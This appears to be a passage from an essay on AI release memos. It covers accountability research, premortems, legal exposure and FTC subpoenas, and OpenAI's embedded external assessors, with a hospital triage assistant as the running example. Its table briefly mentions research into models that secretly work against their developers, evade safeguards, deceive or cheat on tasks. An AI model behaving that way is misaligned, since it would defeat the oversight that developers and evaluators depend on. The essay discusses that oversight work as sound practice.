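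His experience also suggests that a release memo has to be ready while the executive can still say no, unlike a safety report published with a product, which comes out after the decision.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments in which people had to justify their judgements to someone else. They concluded that only some kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. Accountability works best when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reached their decision.

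People who have already committed themselves to a decision may respond differently to accountability. Tetlock and Mellers cite research in which accountability made people more defensive and more willing to keep investing in a failing course of action. If Dr Doyle first sees a memo after she has announced a launch date, it could therefore make her judgement worse, because she would put her effort into defending the date.

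The evidence on accountability is extensive but bears only indirectly on release memos. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments from articles published between 1970 and 2016. None tested a release memo for a modern AI system, and nobody appears to have compared AI release decisions made with and without one. Many experiments of this kind use students, who have no product to launch and no colleagues whose jobs depend on the decision.

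A *premortem*, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, might also help. Before a decision, people imagine that the plan has already failed and write down why. In a 2010 experiment, Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins asked people to assess a plan for handling a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in more ordinary ways. This is useful against overconfidence, but people can also lose confidence in a good plan. The experiment did not show that those who did a premortem made better decisions afterwards.

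The hospital can apply these findings with little effort. On the day the project starts, the board tells Dr Doyle that it will ask for her reasons, but doesn't say whether it wants a launch. The team holds its premortem before it sees the test results. Night nurses should take part, since they may think of failures that a software engineer wouldn't.

The memo should state what the network has already committed to. A good entry would be "The network has announced no launch date, and nurses' rotas stay unchanged until Dr Doyle signs." A worrying one would be "The chief executive promised patients a launch on 1 March." The board should know about such a promise when it reads Dr Doyle's reasons, even though the promise doesn't make the assistant more dangerous.

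The board can also count how many memos led to a delay, a refusal or a smaller release. If 30 in a row ended in an unconditional launch, then by the rule of three, memos probably change the outcome less than 10% of the time. Teams might be submitting only systems that are ready, so the board would need to review a few of the 30 before concluding that the memos were a formality.

### Writing down what a court may read

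An injured patient's lawyer could use as evidence a memo in which the chief medical officer accepts 1.6 serious harms a year, so the network's lawyers may advise Dr Doyle to decide after a conversation and write down as little as possible.

Regulators do ask for such documents. On 14 October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long, for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Such demands help the agency gather evidence before possible litigation. On 26 October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic has said that the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs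 testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

These demands show that investigators may read a memo, but not that a company with fuller records fares worse. A hospital without a memo would still have test results, emails and chat messages, from which investigators could piece together an account of the decision that nobody at the hospital had checked. If the emails showed that staff knew about the 16 misses a month without the screen, the lack of a memo would make it harder to prove that anyone had dealt with the problem.

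Many organisations also have to keep records. US federal agencies need a signed impact assessment for high-impact AI, and the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep their technical documentation for ten years. Destroying documents after a subpoena arrives can be a crime.

Involving lawyers gives a company less secrecy than executives sometimes hope. American courts generally protect requests for legal advice, but copying a lawyer into a business decision doesn't make it confidential. An American hospital can keep some safety analyses out of court by preparing them for a registered patient safety organisation, but this doesn't cover records it would keep anyway.

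The objection is partly right, because people who expect a hostile reader write more vaguely. "The residual risk is low" is much easier to defend in court than an estimate of 1.6 patients a year, but much less useful to Dr Doyle. Lawyers should be free to correct errors in the memo and remove speculation about people's motives. If they want to delete an estimate or an objection, the team should record the request and who approved it.

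The memo could also be fairer to the person who signs it. As written, a lawyer could quote the 1.6 serious harms without mentioning that nurses' misses cause about 12 a year. The team should put both numbers in one sentence, so that no one can quote the whole sentence and leave out the second number.

It should then add a line on what the network tells patients. The FTC investigates unfair or deceptive practices, and it asked the companies for their marketing materials and safety documents. On the day it sent the subpoenas, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled users about its chatbot's safety. If the hospital's app promised that the assistant "never misses an emergency", the memo would prove the promise false. The entry could read: "The app tells patients that an AI answers them, that it can miss emergencies, and when to call an ambulance instead."

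### Insiders who judge their own work

Everyone who writes, reviews or signs the hospital's memo works for the hospital. Even honest employees share assumptions, and they may all have stopped noticing the same problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives protection against "blind spots" as one reason for outside assessments.

An outsider's name on a document is worth little unless the outsider actually reviews it. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ. The inquiry found that QinetiQ had supported BAE's work without reading BAE's reports.

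The rules of access matter just as much. METR (2026) disclosed that it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 under a confidentiality agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its public summary. METR was right to tell its readers this, but they still couldn't know whether OpenAI had asked for changes that affected the conclusions.

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company announced its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They work within the company and see some material that outsiders could not see before.

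| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to monitor and correct training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
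| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | Six weeks from early December; no payment |

The terms are stricter than Altman's promise. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It can also ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report.

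*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which Apollo may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If Apollo's staff are approached by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. She values interviews with employees because they "help you find your blind spots".

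OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Apollo has said the terms fall short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had treated the work as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

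Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors, but thinks the programme breaks Altman's promise. Both judgements seem fair. Some of the terms are better than those of METR's June evaluation. Apollo's terms don't allow OpenAI to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the work's limits publicly as essential. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's complete findings.

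According to OpenAI's announcement, the first assessments focus on training and internal use, so they do not yet review release decisions. Transluce is also not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which includes every model before its release. An assessor who found a serious problem at that stage could tell the board's committee but not the public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security hole that attackers could use, but for a release decision it helps only if the company delays the launch until it has fixed the problem.

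Outside review can improve a decision document, as METR showed when it exposed the faults in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees. But METR agreed with the company's conclusion, and its review came after the release. There is no good evidence on how often an outsider changes a decision to release an AI system.

The hospital can get useful outside help without an embedded team. A clinician from another hospital could write 300 emergency messages without seeing the team's 1,500, perhaps by adapting messages from her own patients with the identifying details removed. If the assistant's true miss rate on her messages were 0.13%, the chance of it missing three or more would be less than 1%. If her messages were much harder and the true miss rate were 2%, the chance would be 94%. Three or more misses would therefore be a strong sign that the original test was too easy. The new test is too small to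 prove that the assistant meets the limit, even if the assistant misses none of the messages.

Two hospitals that review each other's systems may become too lenient, since each will soon need a favourable review from the other. Three hospitals could partly avoid this by reviewing in a circle, so that no hospital reviews its own reviewer.

The memo also needs an entry from the reviewer in her own words, with her name, her employer, and who paid her. She should list what she asked to see and what the hospital refused. Suppose she asked for the last month's complaints about the nurses' replies and the hospital declined, citing privacy. Dr Doyle could still release the assistant, but she would know that the outside review had not covered them, and she could ask someone to send the complaints with the patients' names removed.
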